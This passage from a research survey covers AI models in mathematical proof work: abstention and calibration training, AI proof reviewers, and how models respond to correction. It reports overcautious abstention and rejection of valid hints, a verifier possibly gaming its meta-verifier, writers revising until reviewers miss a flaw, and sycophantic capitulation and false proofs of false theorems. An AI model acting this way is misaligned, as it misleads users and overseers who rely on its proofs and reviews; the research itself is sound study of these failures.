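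In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain why a model can get stuck abstaining. Once it abstains on almost every attempt at a problem, training has almost no better attempts to reinforce, so the model can't learn to solve the problem even if it is capable of doing so. They saw this in a simple maze, where a program could look for the exit or retreat to a safe square. When the reward for reaching the safe square was 0.3 or more, the program soon stopped looking for the exit. When the reward was 0.1, one common training method taught the program almost never to retreat.

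Their remedy is to maximise a different quantity. If $P_S$ is the probability of solving a given problem, $P_E$ the probability of answering it wrongly, and $t$ the reward for abstaining, the new objective is

$$(1-t)\log P_S+t\log(1-P_E).$$

As $P_S$ approaches zero, the first term falls without limit, so the objective strongly pushes a model that always abstains to try again. But the threshold is no longer sharp. If a model answers a problem correctly with probability $p < t$, the objective is highest when the model answers a fraction $(1-t)/(1-p)$ of the time. With $t=0.8$ and $p=0.5$, it should still answer in 40% of attempts.

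The user chooses how cautious the model should be with a sentence in the prompt, such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On AIME, a competition for secondary-school students, the most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% of all problems, and reduced right answers by only 3.1 percentage points. If the ordinary model answered every problem, about a fifth of its answers were right, compared with about two-thirds in the cautious setting, where the model abstained on nearly three-quarters of the problems. At a given error rate, models trained in this way solved more problems than models that were trained with Damani and colleagues' reward and answered only when their confidence was above a fixed threshold.

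How much to reward a model for declining to answer is a matter of judgement. According to *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards can greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

People who cannot retrain a model can describe a scoring rule in the prompt. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, told models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4, and added some general advice about honesty. Under this rule, answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the model is more than 70% confident. They tested this on obscure factual questions, not mathematics. GPT-5 mini answered 56% of them, and 35.5% of those answers were wrong, compared with 53.3% when it answered nearly everything. A model whose confidence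 was accurate, and which answered only when above 70%, would have got fewer than 30% of its answers wrong.

Zong and colleagues also made the model guess whenever it had abstained, to check whether it was abstaining on questions it would have got wrong. It had abstained on 64% of those questions and on 19% of the questions it would have got right. Without the forced guesses, a model that simply refused more often could look more honest than it was.

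### Confidence outside the training problems

These gains shrink outside mathematics. Damani and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained model on five sets of questions from other subjects, mostly general knowledge and science. Its ECE was 0.25, about half the 0.49 of the version trained on right-or-wrong rewards. However, this was two and a half times its ECE on mathematics. A variant that was first trained on worked examples of uncertainty analysis had a lower ECE, 0.18, but it answered only 43.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 50.9% for the model trained without the examples.

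Finlay and colleagues' results depended heavily on the new subject. Their larger model had an ECE of 0.025 on graduate-level science questions, 0.11 on trivia, and 0.40 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions of which it answered only 5% correctly. Right-or-wrong training gave an ECE of 0.94 there, so the calibrated model was much less overconfident, but its confidence was still far too high to be useful. It had trained on problems that a small model could solve up to 70% of the time, which prepared it poorly for questions it nearly always gets wrong.

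Open conjectures resemble SimpleQA in this respect, because failure is the usual outcome. They also lack the known answers that all these rewards depend on. The training problems have numerical answers that are either right or wrong, so a model gets no practice in noticing when it has reduced a problem without solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's confidence was often misplaced in such cases. Theorems from new papers, like those in TCSAlgBench, could give models that practice, since their proofs are known but too recent for most models to have seen. The reward would then depend on another model's judgement of the proof. Even a well-calibrated confidence figure for a whole proof would not tell the reader which step to doubt.

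## Finding the faulty step

Suppose a model is 67% confident in a proof with twenty steps. It may be 98% sure of each step, since $0.98^{20}\approx 0.67$ if the errors are independent, and then the reader has to check all twenty. Or it may be certain of nineteen steps and only 67% sure of the other one, and then the reader has to check just that step. The overall figure doesn't distinguish these cases, however well calibrated it is. Someone who has to fix the proof therefore needs a reviewer (a model instance set to look for errors in a proof that another instance wrote) that identifies where the proof may be wrong.

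### What counts as the faulty step

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes an Olympiad solution that first shows that a set $S$ cannot contain both $d$ and $-d$. A later lemma treats this as if it meant that all nonzero members of $S$ have the same sign. The set $\{1,-2\}$ satisfies the first claim but not the second, so this step is invalid. Everything after the lemma could still follow correctly from it. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) notes that one wrong assertion can make a proof unsound as a whole even when every other line is valid, with no visible sign of the error.

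Many tests therefore ask a reviewer for the first wrong step. But *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that models often make small slips before the mistake that ruins the proof. Its experts so read each proof to the end and separated *recoverable errors*, such as a slip in notation, from *fatal errors*, which break the argument. For repair, this distinction is more useful than the location of the first error, because a recoverable error is quick to fix and a fatal one may require a new proof.

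### From step scores to written criticisms

An early approach was to train models on human labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues had people judge each step of model-written solutions and trained a model on those judgements. This kind of model, called a process reward model, scores every step, so readers can look for errors where the score is low. Human labels are expensive, so later researchers found ways to generate them automatically. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Pandit, Xu and colleagues object that process reward models measure only whether a step could still lead to the right final answer. A false step can pass that test if a later mistake cancels it.

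A score also gives no reason. Newer reviewers write criticisms, which can explain what is wrong but can also be invented. For DeepSeekMath-V2, as we saw earlier, Shao and colleagues trained a second model to catch invented errors. This *meta-verifier* learned to reproduce the grades that experts had given to a sample of criticisms. The verifier's reward became

$$R_V=R_{\text{format}}\cdot\bigl(1-|s'-s|\bigr)\cdot R_{\text{meta}},$$

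where $R_{\text{format}}$ checks the layout, $s'$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s$ is the experts' score and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's grade for the criticism. Because the terms multiply, a correct score earns nothing if the meta-verifier gives the criticism 0. The average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier awarded those grades, however, so some of the rise may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

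The method works because it is easier to confirm an error than to find one. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes OSVerify, a reviewing system that relies on the same asymmetry. A proposer agent breaks a proof into parts and lists as many possible errors as it can. A validator agent separately classifies each one as not real, minor or substantial.

The developers tested OSVerify with a deliberately weak model on 59 flawed and 35 sound solutions to research problems, and allowed it to reject at most 5% of the sound ones. It rejected 58% of the flawed solutions, while a vote among 16 ordinary judgements rejected 36%. A single ordinary judgement could meet the limit only by accepting every solution. With 35 sound solutions, the limit allows only one wrong rejection, so these percentages could change a lot if the reviewer misjudged one more solution.

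A reviewer can also question the writer before giving a verdict. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, call this *prover-verifier deliberation*. Unlike the prover-verifier games described earlier, it involves no training. The prover chooses an answer and supports it with three to five separate claims. The verifier then has three options:

- **Accept**, if every claim is specific, checkable and consistent with the others.
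- **Reject**, if it has found a clear error or contradiction.
- **Challenge**, which means picking the least justified claim and asking a pointed question about it.

When the verifier challenges a claim, the prover must defend it or change its answer, and the exchange continues for up to twelve verifier turns. The system treats an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier, 77% of answers to a set of graduate-level science questions met this condition. Of those, 84.2% were right, about 30 percentage points higher than the accuracy of the remaining answers.

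On a harder set of questions, some weaker pairs of models lost this advantage, and their accepted answers were sometimes less accurate than the rejected ones. A verifier that doesn't know the subject can't tell which claim to challenge. The questions were also multiple choice, so the results do not show how well the method finds errors in proofs. The method is appealing for mathematics because each challenge names one claim, and the user can read how the prover defended it.

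### Checking a proof in pieces

Long proofs are hard to review because a reviewer has to keep track of every definition and assumption at once. Barkallah and colleagues have a model rewrite the proof as a series of modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. A reviewer checks one module at a time and takes the earlier results it cites as given. In the Olympiad solution, this put the claim about $d$ and $-d$ next to the lemma that misused it. A last step traces the errors back to the original text and applies the user's chosen level of strictness. Rewriting can change the proof, so the system can also compare the two versions and correct differences.

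Lean can help with single steps too, but a proof of the whole theorem is no use for this purpose. Suppose a proof goes from $a$ to $b$ and from $b$ to $c$. If Lean confirms that $a$ implies $c$, either of the two steps could still be wrong, as in the earlier example where GPT-6 Astra replaced a false factorisation. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, therefore pick out suspicious steps and formalise each one separately. They also rate how well the formal statement matches the original:

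$$S=\sqrt{S_{\text{premises}}\cdot S_{\text{conclusion}}}\cdot S_{\text{overall}}.$$

Each score lies between 0 and 1. A formal statement that loses all the premises gets 0, even if its conclusion is perfect. The system uses Lean's result as strong evidence only if the match is good.

With GPT-5.4, this method identified the exact first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in 81.4% of 350 Olympiad-style proofs, compared with 72.3% when the same model judged the proofs directly. On 200 university-level proofs, the figures were 84.5% and 75.0%. Lean cannot guarantee that it checked the right claim, because a language model does the matching.

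### How often reviewers find the error

Hard2Verify contains 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for 80 recent competition problems. Human experts spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps, 780 of which they judged wrong. A step that relies on an earlier mistake counts as wrong too. Pandit and colleagues scored reviewers by *balanced F1*,

$$F=\frac{2ab}{a+b},$$

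where $a$ is the reviewer's success rate on sound cases and $b$ its success rate on flawed ones. A reviewer that passes everything has $b=0$ and scores 0.

GPT-5 scored 69.7 out of 100 when asked to find the first error, and 75.7 when it labelled every step and the researchers took the first one it marked wrong. A leading process reward model scored 78.3 on an older, easier test but only 37.3 on this one. The weakest models marked nearly every step as correct, and Llama 3.3, one of these, scored 2.5. Longer reasoning raised the small model gpt-oss-20B's score for labelling steps from 59.7 to 70.9, while a majority vote among many quick judgements made little difference.

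Those models date from 2025 or earlier. Kong and colleagues tested newer ones on 888 proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, and checked whether each model reached the right verdict and gave the right reason for it.

| Reviewer | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
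| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

The last column matters most for repair. About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete explanation, which could send the user to the wrong line. GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 sound proofs, nearly always because it treated a harmless omission or unusual notation as a real error. Opus 4.8 rarely did this, but it accepted most of the flawed proofs. The proofs were harder to judge than average because Kong and colleagues had kept the ones on which an automatic reviewer gave inconsistent verdicts.

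Errors in research papers are harder still to find. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 papers whose authors had later corrected an error in a particular lemma or theorem. Even after eight runs, GPT-5.4 mini missed roughly 40% of these errors, with or without the rewriting into modules. It also flagged several other places per paper. Some of these may be errors that the authors never noticed, so nobody knows the true rate of false alarms. *K2-Horizon* (2026) introduces a similar test, MathErrataBench, which uses authors' own corrections because errors that researchers plant can be unnatural.

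Referee reports give a clearer answer because referees explain what is wrong. GPT-5.5 reviewed 16 proofs in which referees had found 24 errors. It found 66% of the errors when it checked modules and 54% when it read the whole proof, a difference of about three errors. About three-quarters of its flags were correct with either method.

There is less evidence on the newest models. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), GPT-6 Astra located 3,197 errors in two other models' answers to science and general expert-level questions. GPT-6.1 Sol confirmed 42 in a sample of 48, but the two models come from the same developer and may make the same mistakes.

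*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports that OSVerify found mistakes in all eleven OpenAI preprints it examined, and that human experts confirmed them. Liu adds that the main conclusions survived revision. In another case, twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found nothing wrong with a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture in number theory. OSVerify then found an error using GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, and suggested fixes for the three places the error affected. Liu is reporting on his own group's system, and his notes do not count false alarms in these papers.

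### What a second reviewer adds

A proof that has passed review may still be more likely wrong than right. Take some invented numbers. A reviewer passes 90% of sound proofs and 20% of flawed ones, and 10 of 100 drafts are sound. It passes 9 of the sound drafts and 18 of the 90 flawed ones, 27 in all, so only a third of the drafts that pass are sound. In general, if a share $\pi$ of drafts is sound and the reviewer passes a share $a$ of sound drafts and $f$ of flawed ones, the sound share among those that pass is

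$$\frac{\pi a}{\pi a+(1-\pi)f}.$$

This share would be about 25% for GPT-5.5 and 15% for Opus 4.8 at the rates Kong and colleagues measured, again assuming that 10 in 100 drafts are sound.

A second reviewer with the same error rates now checks the 27 drafts. If its mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's, it passes $9\times0.9=8.1$ sound drafts and $18\times0.2=3.6$ flawed ones on average, raising the share of sound drafts to about 69%. If it makes exactly the same mistakes, it passes all 27 and the second review adds nothing. Real reviewers fall between these cases. If the second reviewer passes 60% of the flawed drafts that the first passed, the share of sound drafts is only 43%.

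Kong and colleagues' results show that repeated reviews by one model are far from independent. Their specially trained reviewer accepted 81.4% of sound proofs in a held-out set and rejected 77.0% of flawed ones. They then ran it eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if all eight runs did. If the runs had been independent, this procedure would have accepted only about 19% of the sound proofs ($0.814^8$) and almost none of the flawed ones. It actually accepted 79.4% of the sound proofs and 15% of the flawed ones. The extra runs caught some errors and rejected few additional sound proofs, but the model was likely to miss a flaw again if it had missed it once.

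*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) gives an example of why voting can fail. A student applied Hall's theorem, a result about matching two groups, to a network they had defined wrongly, which made the application meaningless. The ordinary model graders gave credit for each part of the solution separately and ignored the effect of the initial error. Their scores were close together, so no way of combining them could have given the right result.

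Using different models to review a proof helps less if they make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models do share errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Proofs have no fixed list of wrong options, so these figures may not apply to them, but several reviewers could still accept the same plausible false step.

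Najib Idrissi, a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, usually gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically himself. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) explains that their objections often save him time, but that he does not count their agreement as independent confirmation because "their errors are not independent". This is a sensible way to use them because an objection, unlike agreement, gives him something to check, and it is just as useful if only one model raises it.

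### When writing and reviewing go round in circles

Many systems send a reviewer's criticisms back to the writer and repeat until the reviewer approves. In *AI co-mathematician*, the Google DeepMind research assistant, several reviewers must all approve a report before the system marks it finished. Its developers describe two ways this loop fails.

In the first, the writer can't fix a flaw but keeps revising to satisfy the reviewers, until they no longer see the flaw even though it is still there. The developers call this false consensus and say it is relatively rare, though the resulting arguments can be hard for people to untangle too. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) reports the same problem in competition mathematics, where a grader came to accept deeply flawed solutions almost completely. The suspected cause is that each revision responds to the grader's feedback, so the final version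 looks right to that particular grader.

Repetition alone makes this more likely. If a reviewer has an independent 20% chance of missing a flaw in each new draft, and the writer never fixes it, the chance that at least one of five drafts gets through is $1-0.8^5$, or about 67%. (These numbers are invented too.) One remedy, which Barkallah and colleagues attribute to the work on the "cognitive well", is to take individual lemmas out of the proof and check them in a fresh context, without the conversation that shaped them.

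The second failure is endless revision. The reviewers keep rejecting the draft, the writer keeps changing it, and over many rounds the argument fills with invented reasoning. The developers of the AI co-mathematician call this a "death spiral". Their system lets the writer give up and refer the dispute to the user, with a warning that the report is unfinished, but this has not eliminated the problem. Early users have learned to recognise it and to trust the output less when it happens. The developers do not report how often either failure occurs.

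False consensus is the more dangerous of the two for the user because the result looks finished. The error also spreads if later work builds on the approved result. Danus, one of the proof-writing systems in Liu's notes, keeps a shared list of lemmas that have passed review, and one run produced 3,157 of them. Liu reports that Danus's reviewer occasionally approves a false lemma, which was a reason for building OSVerify.

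### What a useful flag contains

A good flag identifies the doubtful step, the kind of doubt and what would settle it. For the Olympiad solution, it could read: "Lemma 5.1 assumes that all nonzero members of $S$ have the same sign. The earlier proposition shows only that $S$ cannot contain both $d$ and $-d$. Proving the stronger claim or finding an $S$ with members of both signs would settle this."

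A flag should identify the smallest possible part of the proof, ideally a quoted sentence, along with any later results that depend on it. It should also state the kind of doubt, because a false claim, a missing argument and an unfamiliar convention need different responses. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) has an agent mark each step as verified, flawed or open, and re-check any step it considers flawed. The agent still failed on some proofs because it did not know that specialists take certain properties of an object for granted. An expert could settle a doubt like that in seconds if the flag presents it as a question about the convention.

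AI reviewers are not very good at judging how serious an error is. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that its o3-based grader sometimes treated a false claim as a missing detail, even though the whole method depended on that claim. In *SnapJudge* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol rated the severity of problems in 17 proofs that human reviewers had faulted and 13 that they had called correct. When a faulted proof was compared with one called correct, the faulted proof had the higher rating 81% of the time. This is better than chance but not reliable enough to decide which reported problems to ignore.

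How to settle a doubt about a step depends on the suspected mistake. Idrissi worries most about passages where an extra assumption slips in, where the model calls a construction natural without checking that it is compatible with the rest, or where the model uses a theorem in a setting it does not cover. In the last case, the flag should include the theorem's conditions and identify the missing one. For a doubtful calculation, a numerical test may be enough, and a small self-contained claim may be worth proving in Lean.

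Kong, Barkallah, Wang and their colleagues all compared flags with errors people had already identified, but did not test whether the flags helped anyone repair a proof. One case from the AI co-mathematician suggests flags can help. The mathematician Marc Lackenby read a reviewer's criticism of a failed proof and realised he knew how to fill the gap.

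## What happens when a user corrects the model

A flag is useful only if the model then fixes the step. In a conversation, the user usually raises the flag, and the user may be wrong. A model that accepts every objection will repair its mistakes but also abandon its correct answers, so we need two rates to describe how a model responds to correction. *Uptake*, $u$, is the rate at which it repairs a wrong answer after a valid correction. *Capitulation*, $c$, is the rate at which it abandons a correct answer after an invalid objection. GPT-4 did badly on both in the CheckMate conversations, where it often apologised and then repeated its mistake.

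### When correction raises accuracy

Suppose a model's first answer is right with probability $a$. The user objects to a share $f$ of the right answers and a share $r$ of the wrong ones. Of the right answers, the model loses a share $fc$, so $a(1-fc)$ remain. Of the wrong answers, it repairs a share $ru$, which adds $(1-a)ru$. After one round of objections its accuracy is

$$a' = a(1-fc)+(1-a)ru.$$

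This assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, that the user objects at most once, and that the model changes its answer only when the user objects. It also treats $u$ and $c$ as fixed, though an expert probably gives better reasons than a novice, and a hard problem probably makes both the user and the model less reliable.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the user. Let $a=0.8$, $u=0.9$ and $c=0.6$. An expert objects to 10% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, and a novice objects to 30% and 20%. Then

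$$\text{expert: } 0.8(1-0.06)+0.2(0.45)\approx 0.84,\qquad \text{novice: } 0.8(1-0.18)+0.2(0.18)\approx 0.69.$$

The expert improves the model's answers by four percentage points, and the novice makes them eleven points worse.

Correction helps only if $(1-a)ru > afc$. A more accurate model has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones it could abandon, so capitulation matters more. Our expert's corrections break even when the model is right about 88% of the time. If the model is right 95% of the time, the same expert's corrections lower its accuracy to about 92%. A real expert might object less often to a model that is usually right, but only if they notice how accurate it is.

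### How high the two rates are

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured both rates in four small open models. One test set was AQuA, a collection of multi-step numerical problems. If the model's first answer was right, the user named a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?" If the first answer was wrong, the model received a worked solution written by a person, presented either as a reference note or as the user's own opinion.

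| Model | First answer right | Capitulation | Uptake from a reference note | Uptake from the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 87.1% | 79.8% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.7% | 91.4% | 90.4% | 85.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 68.9% | 20.0% | 75.9% | 51.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 80.7% | 3.9% | 67.3% | 59.2% |

The two Llama models followed almost any correction, right or wrong. Qwen3 almost never abandoned a right answer, but it also kept about a third of its wrong ones even when shown the full solution. At these rates, according to the formula, corrections from our novice would lower Llama 3.1's accuracy from 61% to 51% and raise Qwen3's from 81% to 82%. Even these estimates are generous to the novice, who would rarely have a worked solution to offer.

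We therefore learn little from a high uptake unless we also know the capitulation rate. In *SycoBench-600*, a multiple-choice test of seven widely used assistants, Sinha (2026) likewise notes that willingness to update does not by itself imply that a model can tell good corrections from bad ones.

Larger models do better on easy mathematics. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on 500 grade-school problems, each with either a wrong hint or a valid one. With four ordinary prompting and self-correction methods, the model followed 8–11% of the wrong hints and accepted all the valid ones. With a stricter method that checks the reasoning as well as the answer, it followed none of the wrong hints but rejected 12% of the valid ones. Rejecting valid hints did little harm because the model could usually solve the problem again by itself,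 but it might not be able to do that with a research problem.

The most informative test of models released in 2026 is in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026). Each arithmetic question describes a small program that repeatedly updates two counters, and the model must determine whether one counter ends up above some threshold. The model answers, the user expresses an opinion or doubt, and the model answers again. Huang and Zhang also ran every conversation without the user's line, because models sometimes change their answers anyway. Each question has only two possible answers, so a model that abandons a wrong answer switches to the right one. The share of wrong answers it abandons minus the share of right answers it abandons is therefore roughly $u-c$.

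When the user was fairly confident of the opposite answer, this difference was +51 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and −16.5 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet's advantage came from redoing the calculation. It showed numerical work in 15% of its replies when the user said nothing and in 70–91% under most of the polite objections, and the large majority of the reworked answers were right. Haiku mostly changed its answer without showing any work. In one conversation, it had correctly traced 54 rounds of the program, but after the user disagreed, it said it was recalculating, showed no calculation, and gave a new wrong value. Both models had their long reasoning switched off, so they may do better in ordinary use.

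### What makes a model give way

An empty objection such as "Are you sure?" contains no information, so it can help only if the model responds by checking its answer. For short factual questions there is usually nothing to check. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that empty challenges on such questions made models abandon right answers but did not lead them to correct wrong ones. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in two small models, which abandoned 42–43% of their right answers under pushback and corrected only 12.5–14% of their wrong ones.

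In mathematics, a model can check a correction by working through the problem, provided it can solve it. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, told 23 open models that several other models all disagreed with them, then tried five instructions meant to stop them from giving in too easily. Every instruction that made the models keep more of their right answers also made them accept fewer valid corrections. On a broad test of knowledge, the strongest published instruction raised the rate of keeping right answers by 7.9 points but lowered the rate of accepting valid corrections by 15.3. Making the models reason through the question before answering improved both rates, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, in subjects where they could reliably work out the answer. On harder science questions and factual recall, it involved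 the same trade-off as the other methods. These results suggest that a model will judge corrections well on problems it could solve anyway and badly on those where the user most needs help, though the pressure in this study came from other models, and users may have a different effect.

Plain objections tend to sway models more than forceful ones. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests, a wrong claim stated with great certainty persuaded models less often than the same claim stated plainly, and adding a one-line reason made it slightly more persuasive. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in five models tested on questions with images, including competition mathematics. A flat statement of the wrong answer usually did the most damage, and a claim of strong conviction was among the least effective. Invalid objections that come with evidence may mislead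 models even more. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025), an older study, found that rebuttals with citations produced the highest rate of changes from right to wrong, while simple rebuttals produced the most changes from wrong to right.

When Islam and colleagues applied pressure in a second message, models replaced between 10.8% (Grok 4.2) and 54.5% (Mistral Small 4) of their right answers with the user's wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced 51.2%. These rates combine mathematics with questions about pathology images, clock faces and stereotypes, so they do not measure how often models give in on mathematics alone.

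In the same study, Islam and colleagues took cases where a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure, replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had produced before the pressure, and had it answer again with the user's wrong claim still in the prompt. On the mathematics problems, 79.2% of the answers became correct again. A written derivation also protected correct answers in Huang and Zhang's arithmetic test. When Sonnet 4.6's earlier message contained only a value and a verdict, the model was 17 to 32 percentage points more likely to abandon a right answer under pressure than without it. When the message included the full calculation, the increase was 4 to 6 points. But a calculation with a planted error also protected the wrong answer, although Sonnet still corrected it in 57% and 38% of replies to two kinds of challenge. The protective effect was also unclear on new problems,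 so asking for full working is a sensible precaution that may not always help.

Islam and colleagues found that a model's reasoning and answer nearly always went wrong together, but the two can diverge over a longer argument. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), the most common failure of strong reasoning models over eight hostile turns was to keep the reasoning correct and change the final answer. A user could catch this error by reading the reasoning as well as the last line. *SPINE* (2026) found that every model it tested abandoned correct positions more often as the number of turns increased, though its questions were not mathematical. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 were the most resistant of the commercial models, and more resistant models were also more likely to return to the right position after a partial concession.

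### When the model will not take good advice

Low uptake of corrections has received less attention than capitulation. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each problem. After each wrong answer, a second model explained the mistake without revealing the right answer, which it could see along with the full solution if there was one. On AIME competition problems, even the best models finished 15–25% below the level they would have reached by solving every problem for which the advice was good. Most of their improvement came in the first two to four rounds.

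In most of the remaining failures, the advice was clear and accurate but the model did not follow it. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same wrong option after being told it was wrong. Jiang and colleagues found that neither overconfidence nor familiarity with the subject explained this. The models had the most trouble with an invented form of multiplication that applied the rules of base 16 to ordinary decimal numbers, and none scored above 20% after ten attempts. A mathematician who introduces a new definition might have the same problem, since the model has to set aside a more familiar one.

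The strongest model in the study was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is long out of date, and newer models probably follow advice better. The study is worth repeating with newer models because its design separates failures caused by bad advice from failures to use good advice.

### Proving false theorems on request

Users can also be wrong before the model has said anything, for example when they ask for a proof of something false. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) tested this in *BrokenMath*, first released in October 2025. They collected more than 600 problems from mathematics competitions held that year. GPT-5-mini saw each problem with its solution and rewrote it as a plausible false theorem. One original problem asks for all functions $f$ on the very large whole numbers that satisfy

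$$f(xy+c)=f(x)+f(y),$$

where $c$ is a fixed positive whole number. Only the zero function does. The altered version asks for a proof that a nonzero function does too.

A former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad then improved the wording and removed statements that were meaningless or obviously false. This left 501 statements, of which 318 came from proof problems and 183 from problems with a final answer. A second reviewer checked 100 of them and found two that were too easy to spot as false and one that might be true.

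Another model sorted the responses, classing a response as sycophantic if it missed the flaw and offered a proof of the false statement. Its labels matched human labels 95% of the time. Petrov and colleagues also gave each model the original problems.

| Model | "Proved" the false statement | Solved the original problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28.5% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.1% | 64.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33.5% | 50.4% |
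| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 48.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 39.6% | 51.7% |
| Grok 4 | 43.0% | 47.1% |
| o4-mini | 46.3% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.5% | 33.6% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 56.1% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.9% | 37.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.1% | 48.7% |

Better problem solvers generally proved fewer false statements, but DeepSeek-V3.1 was fifth best at solving the originals and worst at spotting the false ones.

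Several remedies helped. Telling the model to check the statement before trying to prove it cut DeepSeek-V3.1's rate by 34.4 points. For the small model Qwen3-4B, the same instruction reduced the rate from 55.5% to 43.7%, and repeated self-checking reduced it to 43.1%. When the model was also told that the statement might be false, repeated self-checking reduced the rate to 32.1%. Training Qwen3-4B on examples, about 90% of them good responses to false statements, reduced its rate only to 50.9%. Stated confidence was of little use in choosing between responses. Petrov and colleagues took 16 responses to each problem and kept the one with the highest or the lowest confidence, which reduced the rate by at most 6.4 points.

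### Whether the models knew better

Petrov and colleagues call this behaviour sycophancy. To rule out the possibility that the models simply believed the false theorems, they asked Qwen3-4B to prove each statement's opposite, which is true. It tried to do so in 97.7% of cases. They conclude that the prompt determines what the model argues for, and they take this as clear evidence of sycophancy.

The experiment shows that the prompt determines what the model tries to prove, which is enough to show sycophancy if that just means going along with what the user says. But it does not show that the model knew the original statement was false. A student who has no idea whether a statement is true will also try to prove or disprove it, whichever they are asked to do. Petrov and colleagues write at one point that the model "correctly disproves" the statements, but they measured only whether it attempted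 to. They also ran this test on just one of the weaker models.

Their other results suggest that inability explains many of the failures. GPT-5 gave false proofs for 20.8% of the altered proof problems when it had solved the original, and for 47.2% when it had not. These rates imply that about 100 of its 122 false proofs were for problems whose originals it had failed to solve. The split is approximate because an automatic grader decided which originals it had solved. In those 100 or so cases, the model may have been unable to recognise that the altered statements were false. The other 22 or so are better candidates for sycophancy in the stronger sense, where a model accepts a statement it could have recognised as false.

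When DeepSeek-V3.1 was instructed to check first, its rate of false proofs fell by about half, although the instruction gave it no new mathematics. This result is better evidence than the negation test. Either the model could have found many of the flaws without the instruction, or the instruction made it more likely to reject any statement, including true ones. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) describes a similar pattern outside mathematics, where eight models were less likely to correct a false premise when it came inside a routine task, such as helping with a thesis.

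A cleaner test would show the model a statement and its negation in random order, ask which is true, and then ask for a proof of the false one in a separate conversation. A proof of a statement that the model had labeled false would be clearly sycophantic. In that case, telling the model that it may disagree might be enough to fix the problem. A model that can't identify the false statement would need to get better at mathematics or at reporting that its proof is incomplete.

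### Newer models and false conjectures

In a year, models have become much more honest when asked to prove false statements. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a monthly test built from claims that recent research papers have refuted. One question is to prove that in some finite group of odd order, two random elements commute with probability exactly 1/17. GPT-6 Astra claimed no proofs in its 168 responses to the August edition. It called the statement false in 77 and said it could not prove it in the other 91. GPT-6.1 Sol claimed no false proofs in that edition either.

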